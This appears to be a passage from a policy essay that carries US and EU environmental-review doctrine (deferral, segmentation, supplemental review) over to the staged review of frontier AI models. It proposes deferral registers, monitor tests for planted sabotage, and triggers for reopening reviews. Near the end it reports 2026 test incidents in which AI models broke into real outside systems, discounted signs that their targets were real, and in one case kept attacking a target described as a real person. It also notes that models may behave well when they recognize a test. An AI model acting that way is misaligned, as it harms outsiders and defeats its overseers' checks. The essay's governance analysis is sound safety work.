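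In the oil cases, judges mostly asked whether officials could still refuse permission, while under *Wells* they ask whether officials could already have known about a project's effects. An AI review needs both tests. With only the first, a developer that can still cancel a release might postpone easy questions for convenience. With only the second, a developer that knows nothing about a model's future ability might commit itself to using the model.

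### Why postponed questions get lost

Even a lawful deferral can cause problems later, as the "shell game" complaints to the 2003 task force suggest. People who object to the broad plan may be told that it is too early, and if they object again when a particular project comes up, they may be told that the plan already settled the matter. The task force also found that the public may not understand how much a broad document decides.

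Hobbs Straus' *Council on Environmental Quality Publishes Draft Guidance* (2014), a law firm's memo for tribal governments, describes how deferring detailed study can hurt people who respond too late. A broad decision about federal land might remove the chance to protect a place of religious importance before a detailed study could identify the harm.

In its 2014 guidance, CEQ asked agencies to name a trigger for each postponed question where possible and to explain how the public would learn of the later review. In the shorter kind of study, agencies were also supposed to explain why the postponed effects did not bear on the present decision. This last requirement is the most useful one to copy for AI, because the writer has to check whether the decision rules out any later options. But the guidance was not binding even before CEQ withdrew it, and agencies could state a good plan for later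 work and then neglect it.

### A deferral register for AI

A developer could list its postponed questions in a deferral register, filed with the first review. For each question, the register would give the reason it can wait, the stage at which the developer must answer it, and the person responsible for getting an answer. It would also set out the test, the pass standard and a default.

The default applies if nobody answers in time or the answer is unclear. It serves the same purpose as the no-occupancy clause and should keep the model at its current stage. If the default let the model proceed, a company could get past any question by letting time run out. The stage should therefore be a hold point, which the developer may not pass until a named body has decided.

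The table gives three invented entries for the model in the earlier examples. Real reviewers would have to justify their own numbers.

| | Help with biological weapons | Sabotage during internal use | Safeguards on published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does the model give novices substantial help? | Would monitoring catch harmful changes to company code? | Could outsiders remove the safeguards and get dangerous help? |
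| **Stage** | Near the end of post-training, before anyone beyond the test team uses the model | Before the model can change the company's own code | Before publication |
| **Owner** | Director of an outside biology laboratory | Company's head of security | Director of an outside AI testing group |
| **Test** | 400 volunteers attempt harmless stand-in tasks, half with the model and half without | Testers hide 300 harmful changes in realistic work | Specialists retrain the model using 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, then repeat the biology trial |
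| **Pass standard** | The 95 percent confidence interval for the model's benefit stays below 10 percentage points | The monitor catches all 300 | Same as the biology trial |
| **Default** | Only the test team has access | The model stays on a sealed network | The weights stay private |

The biology question can wait because the planned model's abilities are hard to forecast, and no one outside the test team will have access to the model until the question is answered. Suppose 20 percent of the volunteers succeed without the model. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the model passes only if its measured benefit is about 2 points or less. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 11 points, and the model would fail even if the trial measured no benefit.

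Before training, the developer therefore has to agree on the size of the trial as well as the limit. Otherwise it could run a very small trial and report "no statistically significant difference", which a small trial will often find even if the model is dangerous. Reviewers would also have to decide whether a 10-point benefit is tolerable, which is a judgment about risk that statistics cannot settle.

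A related question, whether the model will learn from laboratory data on dangerous pathogens, cannot go in the register. The developer has to decide it before training, because removing that knowledge afterward is difficult. Reviewers can already examine the data and the filter, so postponing the question would repeat the mistake in *Kern*.

The monitoring question can wait until the company has a model to monitor. If testers plant 300 harmful changes, a monitor that misses 1 percent of such changes would catch all 300 only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Catching all 300 is therefore good evidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of changes like those planted. It is weaker evidence about tricks the testers did not think of, and even a 1 percent miss rate might be too high for a model that makes thousands of changes a day. People or other models should write the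 harmful changes, since the model under test might recognize the test and behave well.

The entry on published weights needs a default with no time limit, because publication is irreversible. The specialists can use 1 percent as much computing as was used to train the model. If they fail to get dangerous help from it, reviewers learn that this much effort with current methods was not enough. A group with more resources might succeed, or one with fewer resources but a better method. Some reviewers might reasonably conclude that no affordable test could justify publishing a very capable model.

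Developers will fairly object that a slow outside owner could hold up a product for months at the company's expense. The register could let the company call in a substitute evaluator after a fixed period, but the model would still have to pass. The register should also record any change to a pass standard and require a new decision before the change takes effect, especially if someone proposes the change after seeing the results.

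### Is starting a training run a commitment?

In some ways, starting a training run resembles signing a no-occupancy lease. The company can still stop the run, keep the model from its staff and customers, or delete it, and nobody outside the company has gained a right to use it. On this view, reviewers could leave almost everything until there is a checkpoint to test.

The resource at stake in the Montana case was forest land. By analogy, the main concern in an AI review is the public's exposure to harm. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the 69-day run in the earlier example costs about $330 million, or $4.8 million a day, but the company can waste its own money without harming anyone else.

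The spending makes refusal less likely. Suppose a later test would detect 80 percent of models with a dangerous ability, and the company would hold back half of the models detected. The later review would then stop only 40 percent of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.5). If nobody is willing to use the power to refuse, it is not much better than the "strict control" that the judges in the Palisades case found inadequate.

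In the oil cases, the government kept the right to refuse a company that wanted to drill, but an AI developer that promises to stop itself is deciding whether to refuse its own plans. For its approval to work like a no-occupancy lease, someone else has to be able to enforce the refusal.

Starting a training run also commits the developer in ways that a later refusal cannot undo. Once training is under way, a thief can copy the weights, and the company cannot get the copies back. Copies taken later in the run are more valuable. Reviewers can examine this risk before the run begins by having testers try to steal a dummy file from the same computers. Security therefore meets neither condition for deferral. The design and the data also have to be settled at the start, at least in outline.

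Some use of the model also begins before training ends, when engineers connect it to tools in post-training. A clause that forbids "use" until after training would not account for this. The approval needs to specify which tools the model may have at each stage and whether those tools can reach anything outside a sealed network.

A training run is therefore most like the 500 or so Montana leases that had a no-occupancy clause over part of their land. The developer needs full answers on data, design and security before it starts. It can leave questions about internal use and release until later if the approval forbids both in the meantime and an outside body can enforce the ban.

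The company could continue some research while it waited for the first review. CEQ's old rules let an agency go ahead with part of a program during a broad review if that part was justified on its own, had its own adequate environmental study, and would not prejudice the final decision. Training small models to compare designs would usually qualify. Starting the main training run would not, because it would settle the design while reviewers were still considering it.

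A developer that refused these terms would be like a company asking for an ordinary lease. Under MacKinnon's rule, it would need a full review, before training began, of everything up to and including release. That review would depend on forecasts, which are least reliable for the most dangerous abilities. Most developers would probably find the restrictions easier to accept.

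## Preventing a program from being split into small pieces

A developer can also avoid a full review by dividing its program into parts that each fall below the threshold for one, even if the whole program is far above it. Environmental lawyers call this segmentation, or piecemealing. Money already spent on the first part also makes the rest harder to refuse.

Lawyers discuss the advantage openly. After a 2025 ruling on a gas pipeline, an alert carried by American Legal Blogger (2025) told companies they could improve their chances of a limited review by "submitting approval for only some portions" of a project. But companies also build in stages for ordinary reasons, such as waiting for customers or money, so courts look mainly at how the parts depend on one another and less at motive.

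### How courts recognize a split program

CEQ's 1978 regulations directed agencies to study "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not go ahead without the other, or if both were parts of a larger action that justified them. Courts added a test of independent usefulness, based on whether the developer would still build one part without the others.

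The standard example is a logging road. The US Forest Service wanted to sell timber in the Jersey Jack area of Idaho, which lies between two wildernesses and had no roads. In its 1974 plan for the whole forest, the Service had promised a separate plan and impact statement for each roadless area before any development. It wrote ten of these plans but none for Jersey Jack. In 1981 it approved a gravel road after a short study that left out the logging and found no significant effect. It then approved two timber sales after short studies that each covered a single sale and also found no significant effect.

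In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), Judge Sneed of the Ninth Circuit ordered a combined statement covering a Forest Service road and the timber sales it would serve. Loggers needed the road to reach the timber, and the Forest Service would not have built it without the sales. The trial judge had thought that a combined statement would require "needless speculation" about the sales. Sneed answered, much as Wright had in the breeder case, that if the sales were certain enough to justify the road, they were certain enough to study. Waiting would also bias the later decision toward selling, because the government could recover most of the road's cost only through timber sales. The opinion supported this reasoning with a letter from the agency's own files, which said that upcoming sales depended on finishing parts of the road early.

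A project made of similar pieces is harder to judge when each piece is useful by itself. Between 2010 and 2013 the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company laid a second, wider pipe beside nearly 200 miles of an old one that carried gas from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. It sought approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate gas pipelines, for four separate projects of about 130, 7, 40 and 8 miles. When FERC studied the 40-mile project, it ignored the other three, although the company was already building one and FERC was considering the other two. Opponents said that the 40-mile project cleared 265 acres of forest and that the four together permanently cleared 628.

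Judge Edwards of the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014). FERC had argued that each project had its own customer contracts and that no endpoint was more logical than another. Edwards replied that by this reasoning FERC could approve a pipeline one foot at a time. All the gas passed through all four new sections, and no customer took any out between them.

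The projects were also financially connected. The first added 350,000 dekatherms a day of capacity (a dekatherm is about 1,000 cubic feet of gas), while the third added 636,000 with less than a third as much pipe. The third project added about six times as much capacity per mile because it filled gaps in a line that was already mostly rebuilt. Tennessee Gas had explained this to FERC when it asked to combine the two projects' costs in its prices.

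The company said it had not known in 2010 that it would end up rebuilding the whole line. Edwards accepted that this might be true, but thought FERC could see the connection by the time it reviewed the third project. A ten-year gap would have supported the opposite conclusion. Judge Brown declined to join this part of the ruling, and Rigney (2015), in *Clogging the Pipeline*, called the court's segmentation analysis improper.

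### When a useful first step makes the next one likely

A first step can pass the test of independent usefulness and still make the second step nearly certain. In the 1980s the University of California, San Francisco, planned to move pharmacy research laboratories into a 354,000-square-foot building in the Laurel Heights neighborhood. A state agency was renting most of the building, so the university's environmental report covered only the first 100,000 square feet or so. The laboratories could have worked in that space indefinitely, but the university had said it would take over the rest when the agency left.

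In *Laurel Heights Improvement Assn. v. Regents of University of California* (1988), the California Supreme Court found the university's environmental report inadequate. Under California law, a report must cover a later expansion if it is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the first project and is likely to change the project's scope, nature or environmental effects. The university had to discuss in general terms what would happen when it filled the building, but it did not have to predict every experiment.

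European governments often require an assessment only above a fixed size, so a developer can avoid one by splitting a project into pieces below that size. Ireland set its thresholds at 70 hectares for new forests and 50 for peat extraction. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice noted that Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had ever been assessed, even though machines were steadily destroying valuable bogs. The court held that a government exceeds its discretion if it relies on size alone and ignores the combined effect of many projects.

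The same court ruled against Spain in 2004 over a 13-kilometer section of a railway route about 250 kilometers long. Spain had treated the section as a minor improvement to an existing line. The judges said this would let a government exempt any long railway from assessment by building it in short sections. In 2008 they applied the same principle to Madrid, which had divided the rebuilding of a ring road into more than a dozen projects. Under these rulings, officials can still use thresholds, but they must add up the pieces of a project before applying the thresholds.

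### *Seven County* and separate projects

Federal challenges to splitting became much harder to win in 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railroad that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railroads, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices. The Board estimated that the additional oil could produce between 0.04 and 0.1 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, but it did not fully analyze the extra drilling in Utah or refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court threw out the railroad's approval, partly because of this omission.

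All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that an agency must study the project it is reviewing but need not study a separate project, even one that foreseeably follows. The Board also had no authority over oil wells or refineries. Kavanaugh told judges to accept any reasonable "manageable line" that an agency draws around a project, and said that even a badly drawn line would not necessarily require a court to cancel the approval.

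Kavanaugh left one exception, for projects that are "interrelated and close in time and place". A ski resort and the houses being built next door, for example, may be a single project within the agency's authority. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) describes this exception as potentially significant, though Kavanaugh told courts to defer to agencies here as well.

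Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. She reasoned that the Board could not lawfully reject a railroad because of what other people would do with the oil, so studying that harm would not have helped it decide. This reasoning implies that an agency with wider powers has a wider duty to study. It is also more useful for AI, because a reviewer with authority over training, internal use and release could act on what it learned about all three.

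CEQ has read the decision broadly. Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* reports that nonbinding guidance from September 2025 told agencies they need not study projects that are separate in time or place, outside their authority, or dependent on a third party to start them. Read literally, the exclusion for projects separate in time would cover the stages of almost any program built in stages. The Court's opinion does not go that far, because it allows closely related work to count as one project.

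Lower courts have mostly sided with agencies. In the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club and Public Citizen v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), the judges let FERC review only a short border section of a 157-mile gas pipeline from West Texas to Mexico. That ruling prompted the advice to submit only portions of a project. Two months later, the same court decided that FERC did not have to study a new pipeline together with the power plant it would supply. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, the judges held that the rule on connected actions did not apply because FERC had no jurisdiction over the plant. The American College of Environmental Lawyers describes a case in which the Fifth Circuit quickly dismissed a complaint about separately approved compressors.

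The older federal cases are weaker now, partly because CEQ has rescinded the connected-actions regulation they relied on. But in both *Thomas* and *Delaware Riverkeeper* a single agency controlled all the pieces, and the work overlapped in time, so either program could still count as a single project. *Thomas* looks safer, since the road had little purpose without the timber. FERC might well win *Delaware Riverkeeper* today if it sensibly explained its choice of endpoints. *Seven County* did not affect the California and European rulings, which interpret other laws.

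Kavanaugh's deference depends on a public agency setting the boundaries of a project. An AI company that set the boundaries of its own program would have an obvious interest in setting them narrowly.

### How AI laws add up computing

The EU's AI Act applies its threshold of 10²⁵ operations to the *cumulative* computing used for training. Its preamble lists the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training). Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model's life begins when the large main run starts. Any later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, even after release. A provider therefore cannot have post-training treated as a new, small project by waiting until the model is released.

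The guidelines apply a different rule to a company that modifies somebody else's model. The company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. For the model in the earlier examples, which took 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the cutoff is 8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is one-third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

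The one-third threshold is very high, given that much smaller modifications may matter a great deal. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model into the R1 reasoning model at about $294,000, roughly 5 percent of the $5.6 million cost of the main run. That work produced DeepSeek's large jump in mathematics scores. An outsider who did the same to a published model would be far below the limit. And if each modifier counts only its own computing, three companies could each add 20 percent in turn without any of them reaching one-third.

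California's SB 53 also adds the operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to those used in the original run. It covers developers who intend to use more than 10²⁶ operations as well as those who already have. Its heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 would have treated outsiders as developers if they fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

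New York's legislature tried to close a different loophole in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered some models trained by knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. The small model was covered if the large one was a frontier model and the computing for the small one cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

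### What belongs in one AI program

A main training run and its planned post-training are the easiest case. The raw model is of little use to customers without post-training, and post-training cannot happen without the raw model, so the two depend on each other as the road and the timber did. They also resemble the gas pipeline, because the cheap later step gets most of its effect from the expensive earlier one. A developer should not be able to file a review of the main run that treats post-training as a separate project, but the developer can still leave detailed questions about post-training to a later stage.

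It is less clear when successive versions of a model count as one program. If a company releases several updates built on the same base model within a year, they probably do. A new base model with a new design and new data is normally a new program, even if the company trains it on the same chips. Within a program, reviewers need to compare each update with the last version that had a full review. Suppose the rules require a new study when a model's score on a hacking test rises by 5 points, and a company releases six updates that each add 3. If reviewers compared each update only with the one before, none would trigger a study, although the model would have gained 18 points.

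In distillation, the dependence usually runs one way, since the small model needs the large one but the company would probably have trained the large one anyway. Suppose the earlier model, with 1.41 trillion parameters, writes 2 trillion tokens of text, and engineers use them to train a model with 100 billion parameters. Writing each token takes about two operations per parameter of the large model, and training on it takes about six per parameter of the small one, so writing the text takes nearly five times as much computation as training on it. The total attributed to the small model therefore depends almost entirely on which computation the law counts.

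| Computing counted | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| That, plus writing the text | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Both, plus training the large model | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The last row is an exaggeration, since the small model does not acquire everything the large one can do, and a company might make dozens of such models from one original. The first row leaves out the reason the small model is any good. A sensible compromise would be for reviewers to reuse the large model's review where the two models are alike and test the small one separately where they differ, for example if its safeguards are weaker or it can run on a laptop. If the company built the large model only to teach smaller ones, the large model is like the logging road, and reviewers should study the whole family together.

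Whether developers can avoid review by splitting work among affiliates depends mostly on how the rules define a developer. Suppose one subsidiary trains a base model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and a sister company adds 0.5 × 10²⁶ of post-training. Together they exceed California's threshold, but neither does alone. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that "the person" has used or intends to use. The two companies could at least argue that neither is covered. An AI review should count the computing of every company under common control, along with that of contractors and partners working to the same plan.

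### Keeping the program small enough to review

These rules could go too far, because everything in an AI company is connected in some sense. Its teams share chips, code, data and researchers, and each model helps engineers build the next. A review of "the company's pursuit of advanced AI" would be as hard to write as the regional coal statement in *Kleppe*.

Courts have faced this problem with highways. When Maryland wanted to widen about 16 miles of Interstate 270, opponents said that officials should have studied it together with other road projects. The judges answered that every road in a network helps traffic on the others, so if mutual benefit were enough to require joint study, no road would count as a separate project. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in 1989 about a golf course at a planned ski resort in California, since the course and the resort would benefit each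 other but each could exist alone.

An AI review could use that distinction between benefit and dependence. A better method for storing data helps every model the company trains, but it is not part of any one model's program. The *Lyng* ruling on animal research supports treating teams that share only a broad goal as separate programs too. Before adding a future model to the present program, reviewers also need an actual plan, such as an approved budget, and not just a researcher's hope of training a model ten times larger in 2029.

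The evidence for dependence will usually be in the company's own documents, as it was for the Forest Service and Tennessee Gas. If the budget for a training run assumes revenue from a product that needs three months of post-training, the company has treated the training run and the post-training as one project. Reviewers would need access to those budgets and the contracts for chips and data.

Because outsiders cannot easily get this information, the company should have to prove that the parts are separate. A workable rule might be that work counts as part of one program if it uses the same weights, or trains on the same model's outputs, and starts within 12 months of the last full review, unless the company shows that it would have gone ahead with each part without the other. Some companies might wait until the thirteenth month to avoid this, but the delay would probably hurt them more than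 the review would, because the industry replaces its best models several times a year.

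## Reopening a review when facts change

A review that covers the whole program can still go out of date. Environmental law deals with this through supplemental review, a further study that an agency does when the project or the known facts have changed materially. CEQ's 1978 regulations required this study in either case.

Deciding whether to reopen a review is usually easier when the project itself has changed. Federal officials approved the first data center on federal land, in Nevada, using a review written for a solar power plant. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that an Interior Department appeals board suspended the approval in September 2026 because environmental groups were likely to show that officials had broken the law. An AI company would do something similar if it used a review of a chatbot to approve an agent that works unattended.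 New information about an unchanged project causes more argument, because somebody has to decide whether it matters.

### The dam at Elk Creek

The leading case on new information concerned a 238-foot flood-control dam on Elk Creek in Oregon. The Army Corps of Engineers finished an impact statement in 1971 but admitted it needed to know more about how muddy the dam would make the Rogue River, a famous salmon river. The state's governor asked for a pause so that engineers could see how Lost Creek, another new dam nearby, affected the water. The measurements supported the Corps' computer model, and it published a supplement in 1980.

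Four Oregon groups sued in October 1985, soon after Congress funded construction. They relied mainly on a memo two state biologists had written that February. The biologists estimated that warming the river by one degree Celsius in January would cut the survival of young spring chinook salmon by 60 to 80 percent. They also suspected that the Lost Creek dam had contributed to a disease outbreak in 1979, when 76 percent of the fall chinook died before spawning. The Corps did not receive the memo until after the groups sued.

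The Corps replied in January 1986 with a "supplemental information report", a short document explaining why it did not need to write a full supplement. By then, state scientists had lowered the estimated loss of young salmon to between 30 and 40 percent. The Corps calculated that the dam would noticeably warm the river in only three months of the year it had studied, and by no more than 0.6 degrees. No similar outbreak had followed the opening of a third dam in the area. Two outside experts hired by the Corps also found faults in the study behind the memo.

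In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an agency must supplement its environmental impact statement if it still has a major action to take and new information shows that the remaining work will affect the environment "in a significant manner or to a significant extent not already considered". The agency need not write a supplement every time it learns something, or it would be "always awaiting updated information only to find the new information outdated". But it must take a hard look at the information before dismissing it. The Court said that the Army Corps of Engineers, the agency in the case, would have needed a second supplement if everything in a biologists' memo and a set of soil maps had been both new and accurate.

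The agency decides whether to reopen a review, and judges overturn that decision only if it is arbitrary. When specialists disagree, the agency may rely on its own specialists. Judges still have to check that the agency gave reasons based on the evidence and did not simply want the matter closed.

The information report is well worth copying for AI because it is quick to write and records why the developer did not reopen a review. The deference is harder to justify. The Corps wanted its dam and wrote its report only after opponents had sued. A company with a product to sell has at least as much reason to dismiss bad news as exaggerated, so it should write the report but leave the decision to an outside reviewer. It also needs a way for outsiders to send it information. Otherwise, a document like the biologists' memo could sit in somebody else's files for months.

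### When no decision remains

The test in *Marsh* applies only if something is left to decide. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) shows how much this condition can exclude. The Bureau of Land Management had adopted long-term plans for federal land in Utah. Conservation groups said that off-road vehicles were now doing far more damage there than before, and they wanted the bureau to consider whether its old environmental studies needed supplements.

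The Court unanimously held that the bureau had no such duty, because the action that needed an impact statement was the *approval* of each plan, which was finished. The dam in *Marsh*, by contrast, was still under construction. In Utah, the bureau would have to study the effects again only if it amended or revised a plan. Legal Planet's *The problem of stale NEPA reviews* (2013), whose author had played a small part on the losing side, says the decision significantly narrowed the duty to supplement. While the case was pending, Yost and Widman had argued that many federal actions are ongoing rather than single events, and that the duty should last as long as the action does.

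Their view fits AI better. A company may approve a model's release on a single day, but the model then handles requests for months, and the company can restrict it at any time. Under the reasoning in *Norton*, the company could say that the action was complete once it approved the release. An AI approval should therefore cover the model's continued operation, so that the company always has a decision left that new information could affect. This approach does not work for models whose weights have been published. New information can still change the review of the next model, and it may justify a public warning about the one already released.

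In its plan for one area, the bureau had also promised "Use Supervision and Monitoring". The Court held that the promise was not a binding commitment and warned that enforcing such statements would lead agencies to write vaguer plans. AI reviews face the same risk. But a duty to reopen a review does little if nobody has to look for new facts, so the reviewer should make monitoring a condition of approval and specify what the company must record.

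### The five-year rule

Congress added a time limit for programmatic reviews in 2023. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lets an agency rely on the analysis in such a review for five years without re-examining it, unless there are "substantial new circumstances or information" about how significant the harm will be. After five years, the agency can keep using the review, but must first re-evaluate the analysis and its underlying assumptions to make sure they remain valid.

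Congress did not define either kind of check. Staff at the NRC, the nuclear regulator, noted this in *Programmatic Environmental Documents* and concluded that their existing practice already met both requirements. They also cited CEQ's advice that an agency need not revise a broad review if it has no more decisions to make, but should examine new information if it plans to use the review for a later decision. An agency can therefore leave an old review alone, as in Utah, until it wants to rely on it again.

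A House bill, the SPEED Act, would have extended the five-year period to ten years, according to a summary from the House Natural Resources Committee. President Trump signed a different permitting law on December 3, 2026, so anyone relying on the five-year figure should check it against the amended statute.

Five years is far too long for a review of an AI program to stay valid. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, an average of 93 days apart. The pace was similar in 2026, when METR tested Mythos 5 in June and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, its second successor, in November. At that rate, a review that stayed valid for five years would cover about 20 models. If developers also quadrupled the computing used in their largest training runs every year, the last model would take about 1,000 times as much computing to train as the first (4⁵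 = 1,024).

The exception for new information would matter more than the deadline, since nearly every new model would arguably count as new information. A developer could therefore keep the structure of the federal rule but shorten the deadline to three months, with an earlier check if something important happens.

### Time, computing and events

Reviewing at fixed intervals catches gradual changes that no single event would reveal, such as outsiders slowly finding better ways to use a model. The company also cannot avoid a scheduled review by failing to notice a change. But if a change happens at a random time, the next review is, on average, half an interval away. That is about six weeks with a three-month interval, and two and a half years, or roughly ten models, with a five-year one. Reviewers also have to do some work even when nothing has changed.

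Added computing is a better trigger during training, when a company may use a lot of it in a few weeks. In the planned run from the earlier examples, a check after every additional 10 percent would come about once a week. Reviewers could verify the amount from records of chip use, and the check would come before anyone had tested the larger model. Some companies' policies already use added computing to decide when to test again. However, a 10 percent trigger would miss improvements that take little computing, such as the post-training behind DeepSeek's jump in mathematics scores. It would also miss new tools and anything that happens after training stops.

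Events that can reopen a review include an unexpected test result, a serious incident, a theft of the model's weights, and the discovery that a safeguard does not work. They provide the most direct evidence that a review was wrong, but only if someone notices and reports them. They also tend to come late, since an incident has to happen first. A company that must reopen its review after every bad result also has a reason to run fewer tests, so reviewers should set the list of tests in advance.

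The events that reopen a review need a precise definition. Suppose a developer forecasts a range for each of 40 test scores, and each range has a 95 percent chance of containing the true result. Even if all the forecasts are sound, about two scores will fall outside their ranges (40 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87), so a rule that reopened the review after any surprise would usually reopen it even when the forecasts were sound. The developer could first repeat the tests with surprising results, which would remove most false alarms caused by noisy measurements. It should reopen the relevant question if the second result is also outside the range, or immediately if the first result is far outside the range on a test of a dangerous ability.

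An AI review would need all three triggers. Most checks would depend on the amount of computing used during training and on the time elapsed after release. An event could reopen a question at any stage.

### The 2026 test incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI models entered real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases the company disclosed between July 30 and September 9. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the test systems were misconfigured and connected to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests,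 according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026).

In a separate case in July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately left internet access on. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. But when the institute's researchers replayed the situation, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often.

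A computing trigger would not have picked up any of this, because no one had added computing. A three-month check might have come weeks too late. The incidents clearly support having an event trigger, and they contradict several assumptions a developer could reasonably have made in an earlier review.

| What people learned | Assumption it contradicts | Review to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| A test network that staff believed was sealed was connected to the internet | The network will contain the model, whatever the model does | Containment for hacking tests, and for any training with tools on similar systems |
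| Models carried on despite signs that their targets were real | A capable model will stop when it might harm a real outsider | Internal use with tools, especially long periods without a human check |
| A test can affect people outside the company | Testing is a safe step that comes before the risky ones | The program review, which should require approval of the test setup *before* dangerous tests begin |
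| Several companies had incidents | A failure of this kind would be one company's mistake | Other developers' reviews that rely on the same assumptions |

The evidence for the first and third rows is very strong, because the events disprove the assumptions. The second row needs more care, because a model that has been told everything is simulated has some excuse for treating it that way, and the four Anthropic cases alone might show only poor judgment about what was real. The institute's replay makes that explanation less convincing for Mythos 5. It does not prove that other companies' models would behave the same way, but it gives those companies good reason to check.

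Each company still had decisions to make, as the standard in *Marsh* requires, because it was still using these models or preparing their successors. The information was also significant unless an earlier review had already considered that a test might harm outsiders. In Anthropic's assessment, as in the Corps' information report, the organization responsible for the project examined the bad news about it. The institute was also investigating its own test. Anthropic and the institute both published useful findings, but neither was a disinterested judge of whether to reopen a review.

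Any new review also had to be quick. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 102 days after its first disclosure and 61 days after its last. Federal agencies normally have two years to finish a full impact statement and one year for the shorter assessment. At the recent pace, about eight new models would come out during a full statement and about four during an assessment.

### Whether work stops in the meantime

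A duty to write a supplement does not automatically stop a project, so opponents have usually had to ask a court to stop it. The dam at Elk Creek was about one-third built when the Supreme Court ruled, and the Corps never finished it. The appeals court had also faulted the Corps' study of the three dams' combined effects, and the Corps had not challenged that finding. In 2008 engineers cut through the unfinished dam to let salmon pass.

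Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that, under the law signed in December 2026, judges who find a flaw in a review can no longer cancel the approval and freeze construction. They can only send the review back for correction. Challengers also have only 150 days to sue. If courts counted that period from the original approval even when the complaint was about new facts, it would often end before the facts appeared. At Elk Creek, it would have ended in July 1982, more than two years before the biologists wrote their memo.

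An AI review needs its own rule, and a sensible one would pause whatever depends on the assumption now in doubt. After the first incident, a developer should have immediately stopped running hacking tests on similar networks, along with any post-training that let a model use tools on those networks. The main training run could have continued if the model had no access to tools, and staff could still have used an older model to edit documents. Stopping everything would have been simpler to enforce, but at the earlier estimate of $4.8 million a day, a ten-day halt to the training run alone would have cost $48 million. A company facing that cost would be slower to report the next incident.

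### Can a review ever be final?

Developers can object that under these rules no review would ever be finished. They have to hire people, sign contracts and promise products to customers, which is hard to do if anyone can reopen an approval. Opponents could also keep a project under review by releasing damaging information a little at a time. The Supreme Court took the problem of endless review seriously in *Marsh*, and it is worse in AI, where researchers publish something relevant nearly every day.

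Reviewers can reopen one question without repeating the rest of the review. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this when power companies apply to renew the licenses of nuclear plants. It has one general environmental impact statement with conclusions that apply to many plants. For each renewal, its staff look for effects that the statement missed, information that seriously changes the expected consequences, and new activities at the plant. If a general conclusion no longer holds, they do more analysis for that plant. Otherwise, they keep using the general statement.

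An AI developer could do the same if its review listed the assumptions behind each conclusion. Suppose a review reaches 30 conclusions, and six of them assume that the test network is sealed. If an incident disproves this assumption, the developer reopens those six. The conclusions about the training data and the model's knowledge of biology stay closed unless they depend on it. The developer can put each reopened question in the deferral register. Once reviewers have answered it, nobody should be able to reopen it with the same evidence.

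Reviewers would still have to redo most of the review after some changes, such as a theft of the weights. Developers might also list fewer or vaguer assumptions so that less could be proved wrong. Reviewers should approve a conclusion only if the developer has said what evidence would reopen it.

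## What AI laws, company policies and bills require at each stage

No AI developer yet needs approval from someone outside the company before moving a model to the next stage, as the review outlined so far would require. Several laws impose duties before release, but most have the company assess its own model and report the results to a regulator or the public.

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act gives little detail on how to assess a dangerous model. That detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025 and which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused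 to sign.

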